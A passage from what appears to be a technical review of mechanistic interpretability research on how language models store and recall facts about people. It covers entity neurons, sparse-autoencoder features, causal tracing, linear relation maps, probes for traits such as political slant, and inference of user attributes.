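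Other evidence counts against an explanation based on words alone. Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, although both names end in "Mexico". The top neuron for Obama was also the top neuron for most misspellings and other forms of his name, and the top neuron for Paris was the same across several languages. These neurons may combine the last word with the words just before it to recognise a name, then pass the result to later layers. This would not explain how those layers find a fact about the person.

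The result was much weaker in models outside the Qwen family. In the table below, a neuron passes the injection test if it restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and does clearly better than both controls. The tests could use up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Entities passing suppression, out of 200 | Of those, passing injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
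| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the 200 entities passed both tests. In OLMo, suppressing the Obama neuron also lowered recall for Trump. All of these models can answer questions about Obama, so a neuron of this kind is evidently not the only way to store knowledge of him. Models without one may spread their knowledge of each person over many neurons, as superposition would predict, and a search that ranks neurons one at a time could easily miss that. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might also explain why the models differ.

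A version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B, a later model, has its top Obama neuron in layer 0 rather than layer 2, and activating that neuron had only a weak effect in the checks that Yona and colleagues list for it. All 200 entities are popular, so the results don't show whether even Qwen2.5 has a neuron for an obscure politician.

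### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A network also needs to detect whether it has stored any facts about a person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found features that seem to do this. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

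They then used existing sparse autoencoders to compare the features active at the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones, or the reverse for features that indicate known entities. For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of entity and picked the top ones. In the smaller model, the best features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of 26.

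In the smaller model, the "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan". The Obama neuron in Qwen, by contrast, usually still responded when the name was misspelt. The two results come from different models and measure different things, but they suggest that a model may partly recognise a misspelt name and still treat it as unfamiliar.

Ferrando and colleagues tested what these features do by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. When they added the "unknown" direction in the smaller model's chat version, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. When the researchers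 altered the weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The steering was strong, with the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on Gemma before its chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, refusal, as one would expect from the persona selection model. A model that hasn't been trained to use that signal may still give confident wrong answers about strangers, as the networks of Zucchet and colleagues did.

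*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. By default, a question activates features that represent being unable to answer. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, "known" features suppress these and the model answers. When the researchers activated the "known" features in a question about an invented man, Michael Batkin, the model made up an answer. The circuit can also fail without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Probably his name activated the "known" features strongly enough to suppress the refusal, but the model had not stored the particular fact.

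These features belong to the shared part of the network's knowledge, because the same few serve for every name. They aren't specifically about people, since those that Ferrando and colleagues found work for songs and cities too. (Basketball players were the only people they tested.)

### Are features better units than neurons?

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons and features in the same two Gemma 2 models. They used ParaRel, a collection of facts each worded in several ways. For each fact, they set the most active neurons or features to zero and measured by what fraction the probability of the correct answer fell. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to predict when each neuron or feature would be active, and correlated its predictions with the real activations.

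| Model and units | Average drop in probability | Average correlation with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, neurons | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B, features of MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, features of the stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, features of MLP activations | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B, features of the stream after the MLP | 0.84 | 0.59 |

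Zeroing a single feature of the stream lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of zeroing a single neuron. Features were also better than neurons for choosing which weights to remove when erasing invented private facts.

However, a feature of the residual stream can contain what every earlier layer has added about a person, whereas a neuron contributes to only one layer. It is fairer to compare neurons with features of the MLP activations, where the gap is smaller but still large. The feature test also replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is imperfect even when no feature is set to zero, so the replacement itself may cause part of the drop.

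*The Knowledge Microscope* also tried principal component analysis in place of the autoencoder. Removing the most active principal components lowered the probability by 0.45 in the smaller model, compared with 0.73 for autoencoder features. A fact about one person may well not lie along directions that explain much of the variation among all the others. But the autoencoder has many more directions to choose from, which would give it an advantage regardless.

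A larger dictionary can change what counts as a feature. When Chen, Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries of 9,216 features with ones up to eight times as large, features split into finer ones within the same clusters. For the same network, a small dictionary might have one feature for American presidents, a larger one might have a feature for Obama, and one larger still might separate Obama the candidate from Obama the author. Chen, Cao and colleagues leave open whether the features have a stable underlying structure, and acknowledge that features, unlike neurons, are not natural units of the network. Ladner and Althoff measured instability under paraphrase, which is a further reason not to treat one feature as the place where a person is stored.

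These doubts affect some findings more than others. Ferrando and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a direction, then showed that adding or removing it changes what the model does. That result would stand even if the autoencoder had found the direction by chance. A claim that Claude has one feature for Einstein, or none for an obscure chemist, depends much more on the set of features the autoencoder learned.

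The comparison of neurons and features also tested whether each kind of unit responds only to its own facts, but it grouped facts by relation, not by person. The researchers took five relations, including employer, record label and position held, and varied the share of input facts that involved them. The corresponding features became steadily more active as that share rose, while the neurons were active even when it was zero. A feature that responded to the office held by any politician, and to nothing else, would have passed this test even though it didn't distinguish Obama from Merkel.

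## Tracing how a fact about a person is recalled

To complete the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to get from the two words of his name to "basketball". Finding a neuron that responds to Jordan doesn't explain how the model does this. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) traced how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, answers this kind of question for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The table shows the steps, though the one that brings in the words "plays the sport of" comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two other small models.

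| Step | Where it happens | Shared or particular |
|---|---|---|
| Bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" | Attention, layers 0 and 1 | The same for every name |
| Turn the two names into a description of the man | MLPs, mainly layers 2 to 6, at "Jordan" | The same layers serve everyone, but they have to store which names go with which sport |
| Bring "plays the sport of" to the end of the prompt | Attention, before the sport arrives | The same for every person |
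| Copy the sport from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt | A few attention heads in the middle and late layers | Mostly the same for every athlete |

On this account, the lookup in the MLP layers is the only step that must contain anything specific to Jordan.

### Causal tracing

The method that first pointed to these MLP layers is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used on 1,000 factual statements. It compares a clean run, a run with the name corrupted, and a run that also restores one clean activation. To corrupt the name, Meng and colleagues added random noise to its input vectors, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. In the last run they put back the vector saved from the clean run at one token and one layer. With P for the probability of the correct answer, they calculated

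total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 70% in the clean run, 10% when noise is added to Jordan's name, and 40% when one saved vector is restored. The total effect is 60 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that vector is 30. Repeating the last run for every token and layer produces a map of where restoring a saved vector raises the probability most.

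In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also recovered a lot, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. When Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLPs had added at the last token of the name, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they restored what attention had added there.

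To check whether the MLPs were just passing along something computed in earlier layers, Meng and colleagues restored the vector at an early layer but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The early vectors then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way caused no such change. The middle MLPs therefore have to process the clean name before it can lead to the answer.

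A restored vector contains everything the model has computed about Jordan by that layer, including that he is a man, an American and an athlete. Causal tracing therefore can't separate his coordinates on directions shared with other people from facts specific to him. It also doesn't measure what the words "plays the sport of" contribute by themselves, because those words are intact in all three runs.

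Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve a person's properties at the last token of the name, and that attention later copies their sum to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, which layer holds a fact about Jordan depends partly on chance during training.

### Enriching the name and extracting the answer

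Geva and colleagues tested where information has to travel by using attention knockout, which prevents one token from drawing on another. It sets the attention score between them to minus infinity, so that the attention weight becomes zero. They applied it to the last token of the prompt in blocks of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Blocking the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation ("plays the sport of") before it receives anything decisive about the person.

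To see what the vector at the name contains, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final output step, which turns a vector into a ranking of words, directly to it. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the top words in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The model processes text from left to right, so it reaches "Montana" before the question and must retrieve these associations whatever the question is. They call this stage enrichment.

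They measured enrichment as the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. In the upper layers this share approached 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the name reduced it by about 88% in GPT-2, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention there. However, the measure counts general words as well as those specific to the person. Montana's list also contained "career", "National" and "Award", which would suit thousands of athletes.

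The remaining stage is extraction. The attention output at the end of the prompt ranked the model's eventual answer first in at least one layer for 68.2% of the questions, compared with only 31.3% for the MLP output. Just before extraction, the vector at the name ranked the answer about 1,000th on average, so attention doesn't simply copy whatever is most prominent there. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers a version of the name's vector from before enrichment, extraction fell by up to half.

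Attention weights may also store some facts about particular people, which would complicate the division between a particular lookup and a shared extraction. The same study found that in about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% of those in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, a few of which held hundreds each. The estimate is rough because it uses the raw vectors of single tokens, whereas the heads normally receive processed ones.

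### The athletes and the lookup table

Nanda and colleagues chose athletes because a sport is a simple fact with many examples. According to the second post in their Google DeepMind series, they kept only athletes for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, and they began each prompt with an example about golf. Pythia may have guessed some of the sports correctly by luck, since random guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, but the 50% threshold makes this less likely.

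The team then replaced parts of the network with simpler ones and checked how often the result still gave the right sport. They first replaced everything after layer 16 at the name with a linear classifier made from the weights of one attention head (number 20 in layer 16) and the output vectors for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Removing all the text before the name also made little difference, as did switching off attention from layer 2 onwards. With both changes, the classifier was right for 85% of athletes at layer 6 and for up to 94% if the team kept more MLP layers.

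For athletes whose names have two tokens, the input to the lookup was close to a plain sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the last. A sum like this is not enough to identify anyone. Suppose each name contributed a fixed score for basketball, and that a total above some threshold t meant "plays basketball". Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, so

(Michael + Jordan) + (Tim + Duncan) > 2t

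But the same four scores can be regrouped as (Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan), so at least one of those pairs must also be above t. The model would then classify an invented Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan as a basketball player. To avoid this, it needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination of names, which the MLPs provide.

#### The search for structure inside the table

The team hoped to explain how individual neurons in the MLPs do this. Three results counted against one hypothesis, that certain neurons detect "Michael" together with "Jordan" and directly add everything the model knows about him. The MLP layers depended on one another's outputs, so the lookup took more than one step. The neurons that fed the classifier already received input that distinguished Michael Jordan from Keith Jordan and Michael Smith, so earlier neurons had done some of the combining. And when the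 team replaced one neuron's activation at a time, the neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan had little tendency to matter for other facts about him.

This last result suggests that, at least in Pythia, Jordan's sport and his other attributes depend on different neurons within the same few layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, a single entity cell affected recall of Obama generally. The two models may store people differently, or Pythia may also have such a neuron but with enough backups that replacing it alone does little.

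The team's other main hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each full name into a nearly unique code, which later MLPs look up. In support of this, the MLPs gave "Michael Jordan" a component that no average of similar names could reproduce. But if the early layers only scrambled names, a linear classifier could not have read the sport until the lookup began, and its accuracy improved steadily throughout those layers. Those layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. Nanda and colleagues rejected the strict version of the hypothesis but could neither prove nor rule out a weaker one.

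They did find a neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players than for other athletes and whose output fed the head that extracts the sport. It also responded to other text about sport, so it belongs to the shared part of the network's knowledge. A neuron like this helps to represent "baseball" for many players, but it doesn't explain how the network links George Brett to baseball.

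Nanda and colleagues argue that there may be no interpretable explanation of how the early MLPs look up these facts. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict which sport George Brett plays, so there is no rule for the network to learn and no reason for training to produce meaningful intermediate steps. They also trained tiny networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers and found those no easier to interpret. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a table that maps names to descriptions, and studying the descriptions.

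In a later review of the project, Nanda called its results "fairly negative" and said they had moved him away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. He still said it was one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased.

The negative result is probably narrower than it may seem, because the team deliberately chose facts without much structure. In the formula for h(p), "baseball" is a shared direction, and playing baseball is a coordinate. The network can use that direction for every player, but it has to memorise which names get the coordinate. Recalling a trait that the model could partly infer from others might involve intermediate steps that a researcher could recognise.

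### One map for each relation

If the descriptions have a common format, the same operation should read a given attribute from all of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with a linear map for each relation:

attribute ≈ W × person + b

Here "person" is the vector at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and "attribute" is the vector from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W and the offset b are the same for everyone. To get W, Hernandez and colleagues calculated how much each number in the attribute vector would change if each number in the person vector changed slightly, and averaged these rates of change over eight examples. The offset b is the average of the part of the attribute vector that these rates don't account for. They multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, because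 the calculation underestimates how strongly the answer depends on the person.

They then applied the map to other subjects and counted how often its top word matched GPT-J's. The words matched 78% of the time for athletes' sports, about 85% for capital cities, and between 41% and 46%, depending on the wording, for people's occupations.

As with the probes that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on half of their invented people, success with people left out of the fitting is evidence for a shared part. With a private code for each athlete, a matrix calculated from eight of them would be useless for a ninth. Substituting the formula for a person into the map shows what has to be common to them:

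W h(p) + b = (W μ + b) + Σₖ cₖ(p) W vₖ + W r(p)

The bracketed part is the answer for the average person. The next term shifts that answer according to p's coordinates, and the last adds whatever the map can extract from the facts specific to p. A successful map means that later layers can treat a given direction the same way for everybody, but it doesn't establish how few directions the model needs.

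The constant part accounts for some of the agreement. Across all relations, a map that ignored the subject matched the model 17% of the time, compared with 43% when W had its original size and 59% when Hernandez and colleagues scaled it up. The same method gave much worse results when applied to the name's vector before the early layers had enriched it.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps in reverse. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, they calculated the change in his vector that should produce that change in the answer:

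change in person = W⁻¹ × (guitar − trumpet)

The researchers used an approximate inverse that keeps only the most influential directions. Adding the change to the vector produced the intended answer 90% of the time for sports and 55–58% for occupations. This shows that the vector affects the model's answer as well as representing the fact, although the intervention changes only one run of the model and not its weights.

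#### Where the maps fail

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including some about countries, companies and ordinary words, using only facts that the model could recall. They found linear maps that worked for most subjects in only 48% of the relations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time. The maps did worst when the answer was the name of a person or company, perhaps because a single layer doesn't have room to represent so many possible names in a linear form.

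Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model of similar size. Maps for capital cities agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and maps for a person's father only 7.5%. Neither study included "wife of", but it is more like "father of" than "plays the sport of". A simple map from the vector at "Obama" may therefore fail to recover Michelle Obama's name, although the model can produce it.

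Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the difference lies mostly in the descriptions of people and things rather than in the relations. They gave the model the neutral prompt "X is known for" and calculated an average map from other subjects of the same type, such as other people. For a given person, this map ranks the words the model is ready to produce, without using any information about the relation being tested. Across 28 relations, the separate map for a relation worked better when the average map ranked the model's answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The association also held in the six other models they tried.

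A linear map can read a fact about a person when the fact is a prominent part of the model's description of that person. When OLMo wrote freely about athletes, it mentioned their sport in 69% of cases. It mentioned a person's father in only 11%. Rohweder and colleagues also cite earlier work in which linear maps did better when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training text. The model may include frequently repeated facts in its general description of a person but need further computation to retrieve rarer ones.

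But prominence doesn't explain everything. The maps for fathers and mothers did 38 and 30 percentage points worse than prominence predicted, probably because almost every person has a different answer. The map for a person's university did 26 points better because the team, like Hernandez and colleagues, scored only the model's first token, which was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. They also chose the best layer for each relation using the same subjects they scored, which may have inflated the maps' scores. The team also observed that the model sometimes confused obscure actors with other people who had the same surname, as one might expect from a lookup that depends on the name.

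### Several mechanisms that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that recall in Pythia 2.8B is less orderly than the route in the first table, which suggests that the model retrieves only a sport at the end of the prompt. Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raises the score of each possible next word. For attention heads, they could also separate the contribution of the name from that of the relation.

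Some heads, called subject heads, read almost entirely from the name and add the same attribute whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball" significantly. Relation heads read from words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the person is. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of many sports without favouring the right one.

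None of these needs to find the answer alone. The invented scores below show how two of them could do it together.

| Source | basketball | tennis | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's name | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "plays the sport of" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only possible words, the scores from the name alone would give "basketball" and "NBA" a probability of 47% each, and the scores from the relation alone would make "basketball" and "tennis" equally likely. Adding the two sets of scores gives "basketball" a probability of 79%.

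The relation's contribution is part of the shared model of people and would be much the same for someone the network doesn't know. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with their outputs for other subjects, performance did not fall on average. Each subject head also serves many people, but what it adds depends on the description at the name; a head that extracts sports, for example, extracted none for Stephen Hawking.

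Localisation is harder to establish when several components each add to the right answer, because removing one may only lower that answer's probability, and restoring one may not be enough to recover the answer. Causal tracing also misses the relation heads, because it corrupts only the name.

Chughtai and colleagues tested a small, hand-written set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. They found similar mechanisms in several other models of the period, but the relation heads in larger models seemed to depend more on the subject. The mixed heads also show that the two sources are not fully separate. Some information about the subject had already reached the relation words, so part of what a head read from "plays the sport of" was about Jordan.

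Chughtai and colleagues point out that this mechanism works only from a name to an attribute. A path from the attribute back to the name would have to start from different tokens and end in different output vectors. They offer this as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, though their evidence is indirect.

### Is the whole person at the last token?

All these studies look for the person mainly in the vector at the last token of the name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of the name that vector contains. They took the vector from a model's run on a news text and gave it to the same model without the text, along with an extra input vector trained to prompt the model to write out the name. Their example, "Mandelbrot", has four tokens, so the model would have to recover the whole surname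 from the vector at the final "t".

The best models, with up to 7 billion parameters, exactly reproduced 65% of the names of people, places and organisations, but only 9% of random three-token sequences. The models therefore process names differently from random sequences, as they would have to if they looked up whole names. How often a name appeared in the training text mattered more than how many tokens it had, so the descriptions of frequently mentioned people are easier to identify.

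When Morand and colleagues also supplied the original text, accuracy in one model rose from 64% to 93%, because the model could copy the name from it. They conclude that the vector at the last token does not in general contain the whole name, and they got better results by averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens. This qualifies the earlier studies but doesn't overturn them, since a vector could be enough to recall someone's sport but not to spell his name. Many of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the right name, and the test counted "New York City" as wrong if the text had said "NYC".

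The result matters most for rare names and for people who appear only in a prompt. While the name is still in the text, later layers can use attention to read its earlier tokens, so the model has less need to gather all the information at the last one. A researcher who reads only the last token's vector could therefore miss part of the information the model uses about an obscure person, even with a method that works well for Michael Jordan.

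## Reading a person's traits from activations

A linear probe works much like the maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted for each relation, but it produces a number. It can therefore also read traits that have no one-word answer, such as how conservative a politician is:

estimate for p = w · h(p) + b

The weights w and the offset b are the same for everyone. As with the maps, good estimates for people left out of the fitting are evidence of a shared axis, though that axis may correspond to something other than the intended trait.

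### Historical figures

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 through three Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes to predict the year of death from the residual stream at the last token of each name. For people not used in training, the predictions explained 78.5% of the variance in year of death in the smallest model and 83.5% in the largest. Nonlinear probes did at most slightly better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which fits the enrichment stage that Geva and colleagues described.

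Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own method, using countries as the example. Applied to people, the objection is that a model might have a separate feature for each century but no timeline. A probe could still estimate roughly when a person lived by multiplying the "nineteenth century" feature by 1850, the "eighteenth century" feature by 1750, and so on. The order of the centuries would then come from the researcher's labels rather than from the model.

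Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model places people on a timeline or has a separate feature for each century. They left one century at a time out of the probe's training data, so the probe could not learn a date for that century's feature. For each person, they measured error as the share of people whose estimated dates were closer to that person's true date than the person's own estimate was. Random guessing would give 50%. In the smallest model, leaving out the century raised the error only from 12.9% to 13.3%. This favours a timeline, though they note that features for overlapping groups could produce the same result.

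A later control in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) weakens the case. It replaced the network's activations with static vectors, which record only the words that tend to appear near a given word or name. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name explained 42–57% of the variance in year of death. A second set of static vectors has one vector per Wikipedia article, trained on the words around links to that article. For the 63% of historical figures who have one, these vectors explained 80% of the variance, compared with 82% for the smallest Llama, a difference within the margin of error.

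The probes mostly recover the century. The dates span almost 2,800 years, so knowing only each person's century would explain more than 99% of the variance. Llama's probe had a median error of 95 years, and within a century its estimates had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true dates. Barenholtz also left out a fifth of the people at a time, in order of death, which made gaps of well over a century. Llama's probe then explained only 19% of the variance.

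Wikipedia vectors are a clear case of separate storage, since each person has their own row in a table. One probe still works for everyone, because people of the same century appear near the same words in the text. A successful probe therefore shows that the descriptions of different people share a format, but not that the network has a model of how lives fit into history. Shared labels such as "nineteenth century" would provide that format as well as a timeline would.

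The exact year of death doesn't seem to lie on any shared axis that these probes can find. *Concept Incongruence* (2025), a study of models told to play historical figures, used probes to predict whether someone was already dead in a given year, up to 30 years before or after the actual death, and found no reliable linear representation of this in Llama. A model may still be able to state the year when asked, perhaps through extra steps like those it seems to need to name someone's father.

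### The politics of legislators

Political scientists use a score called DW-NOMINATE to place each member of the US Congress between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative), based on how the member voted. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the scores of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019–2021, including the president. They asked three small chat models to write a statement by each politician, trained a probe on every attention head using half of the politicians, and tested the probes on the other half.

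Probes on the best heads, mostly in the middle layers, ranked the unseen politicians with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores. But a probe that detected only party would reach 0.87 if the parties were the same size and every Democrat had voted to the left of every Republican, so the overall correlation can't show whether the models distinguish a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one.

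The probes picked up something broader than party membership. Kim and colleagues applied them, without refitting, to models writing as 400 American news outlets. The 32 best heads together ranked the outlets by political slant with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, which also counts against the possibility that the models had only memorised published scores for politicians. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, also argued against memorisation, using only a chat model's answers. They asked it to compare pairs of senators and combined its judgements into a scale that correlated strongly with existing scores. They concluded that the model probably synthesises what it has read about senators.

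The same axis works for newspapers and senators, so it isn't specific to people. Ferrando and colleagues' features for known and unknown names weren't either.

To test whether the political axis affects what a model writes, Kim and colleagues changed the output x of each selected head to

x′ = x + α σ w

where w is the probe's weights, σ is the usual spread of the head's activations and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The models then wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, without naming a politician. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay, and its ratings closely matched those of ten human judges on a sample. The correlation between α and the slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, reports that a direction found with probes trained on Congress also shapes what Llama 3.1 8B writes.

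A direction fitted on politicians can therefore change text that isn't about any of them. It is less clear that this amounts to causal localisation, because Llama's best result came from changing between 64 and 96 of its 1,024 heads at once, and changing more heads generally worked better.

### What a chatbot infers about its user

Users are a useful test of the shared model, because the network has to infer their traits from the conversation.

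Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, each with an assigned age group, gender, level of education or socio-economic status. They added "I think the age of this user is", or the same words with another trait, to the end of each conversation, and trained "reading" probes on the model's activations at the last token.

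Chen and colleagues also trained "control" probes at the end of the user's last message, without the added words that prompt the model to guess a trait. These probes were nearly as accurate, so the model had evidently already inferred the traits without being prompted to.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socio-economic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
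| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success with reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success with control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

For the steering test, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on that trait. They pushed the activations in ten neighbouring layers towards one value of the trait and then towards the opposite value. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the direction of the push, a task in which guessing would be right half the time. In one case, the model initially offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socio-economic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

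The control probes were slightly worse at reading every trait but better at changing the model's answers. So the direction that best reveals a trait may not be the one that most affects later layers.

The imaginary users also make the reading test easier than real people would. The prompts told the language models to reflect the user's trait in each conversation, which encourages stereotypes. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy rises with depth, which suggests that the probes don't rely just on the words of the conversation. A comparison with static word vectors would be a stronger check. Barenholtz averaged such vectors over stories written to convey one of 12 emotions without naming it, and could identify the emotion from the averages 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% by guessing.

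Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed 19 real users the model's inferences about them. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. However, all 19 users had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming the two oldest users were under 65. The sample was too uniform to show that the probes work on real people.

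The dashboard labelled one of these users, a man, as female, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses to him. These recommendations suggest that the model had wrongly inferred he was a woman and that the probe had detected this inference correctly.

#### Decoders that answer questions

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) build their method on this distinction in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce. They ask a model a question whose answer depends on the trait, such as where the user can renew a driving licence. If the model names an office in Tokyo, its "revealed belief" is that the user lives in Japan. They judge a reading of the activations by whether it matches that belief and whether changing the reading changes the model's behaviour.

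A decoder is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in words. The technique comes from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024). Choi and colleagues trained decoders for two Llama 3.1 models on artificial prompts covering 74 attributes, such as how often the user exercises. They kept only prompts that had clearly influenced the model's answers. The decoders could also answer questions about attributes absent from their training, including gender.

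On real conversations, a decoder identified the user's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's belief about the user's gender, as revealed by the model's answers, 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders. This suggests the decoder picks up some of what the model infers about the user, including its mistakes. But this test covered only gender in the smaller model, because most questions that might reveal a belief also influence it. For example, when asked for a story about the user, the model nearly always wrote about a woman.

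A decoder is also a weaker test of a shared axis than a linear probe. It has learned about people from its own training, so it could find "shopping for a dress" in the activations and infer the person's gender itself. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang et al., 2025) limits the decoder's input to a short list of active concepts, which a researcher can inspect, and reports that such a decoder can still reveal user attributes accurately.

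A decoder that received activations from one middle layer was often good enough for reading a user's traits, but Choi and colleagues could reliably steer the model's behaviour only with a decoder that received activations from all the layers. In the terms of the first section, the traits have representational localisation in one layer but not causal localisation.

### Keeping two strangers apart

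Age and gender place a user in a group, and detecting them in the activations doesn't show which person the network assigns them to. If a man asks for help with a present for his sister, the activations must represent a woman without representing her as the user. If a prompt introduces Ines, a lawyer, and Marta, a nurse, a network that represented only the presence of those four words would have no information about which woman was the nurse. Conversations in which the only person is an imaginary user are a poor test of whether a network assigns traits to the right person.

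Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this by adding a kind of tag to the vectors. In simplified form:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| Ines | description of "Ines" + a₁ |
| lawyer | description of "lawyer" + b₁ |
| Marta | description of "Marta" + a₂ |
| nurse | description of "nurse" + b₂ |

When asked about Marta's job, the model retrieves the job whose tag corresponds to hers. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped two people's tags, the model answered questions about each person with the other's attributes. The tags encode only which pair a word belongs to.

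On this account, a network doesn't have to collect everything about Ines in one vector. Her job can remain at the token "lawyer" and her husband's name at "Tomas", with matching tags to connect them. A search for a single place that stores the facts about a stranger like Ines may therefore fail even when the network answers every question about her correctly. For a famous athlete, by contrast, models build an enriched description at the athlete's name. A model could use both this description and matching tags when a prompt adds a new fact about the athlete.

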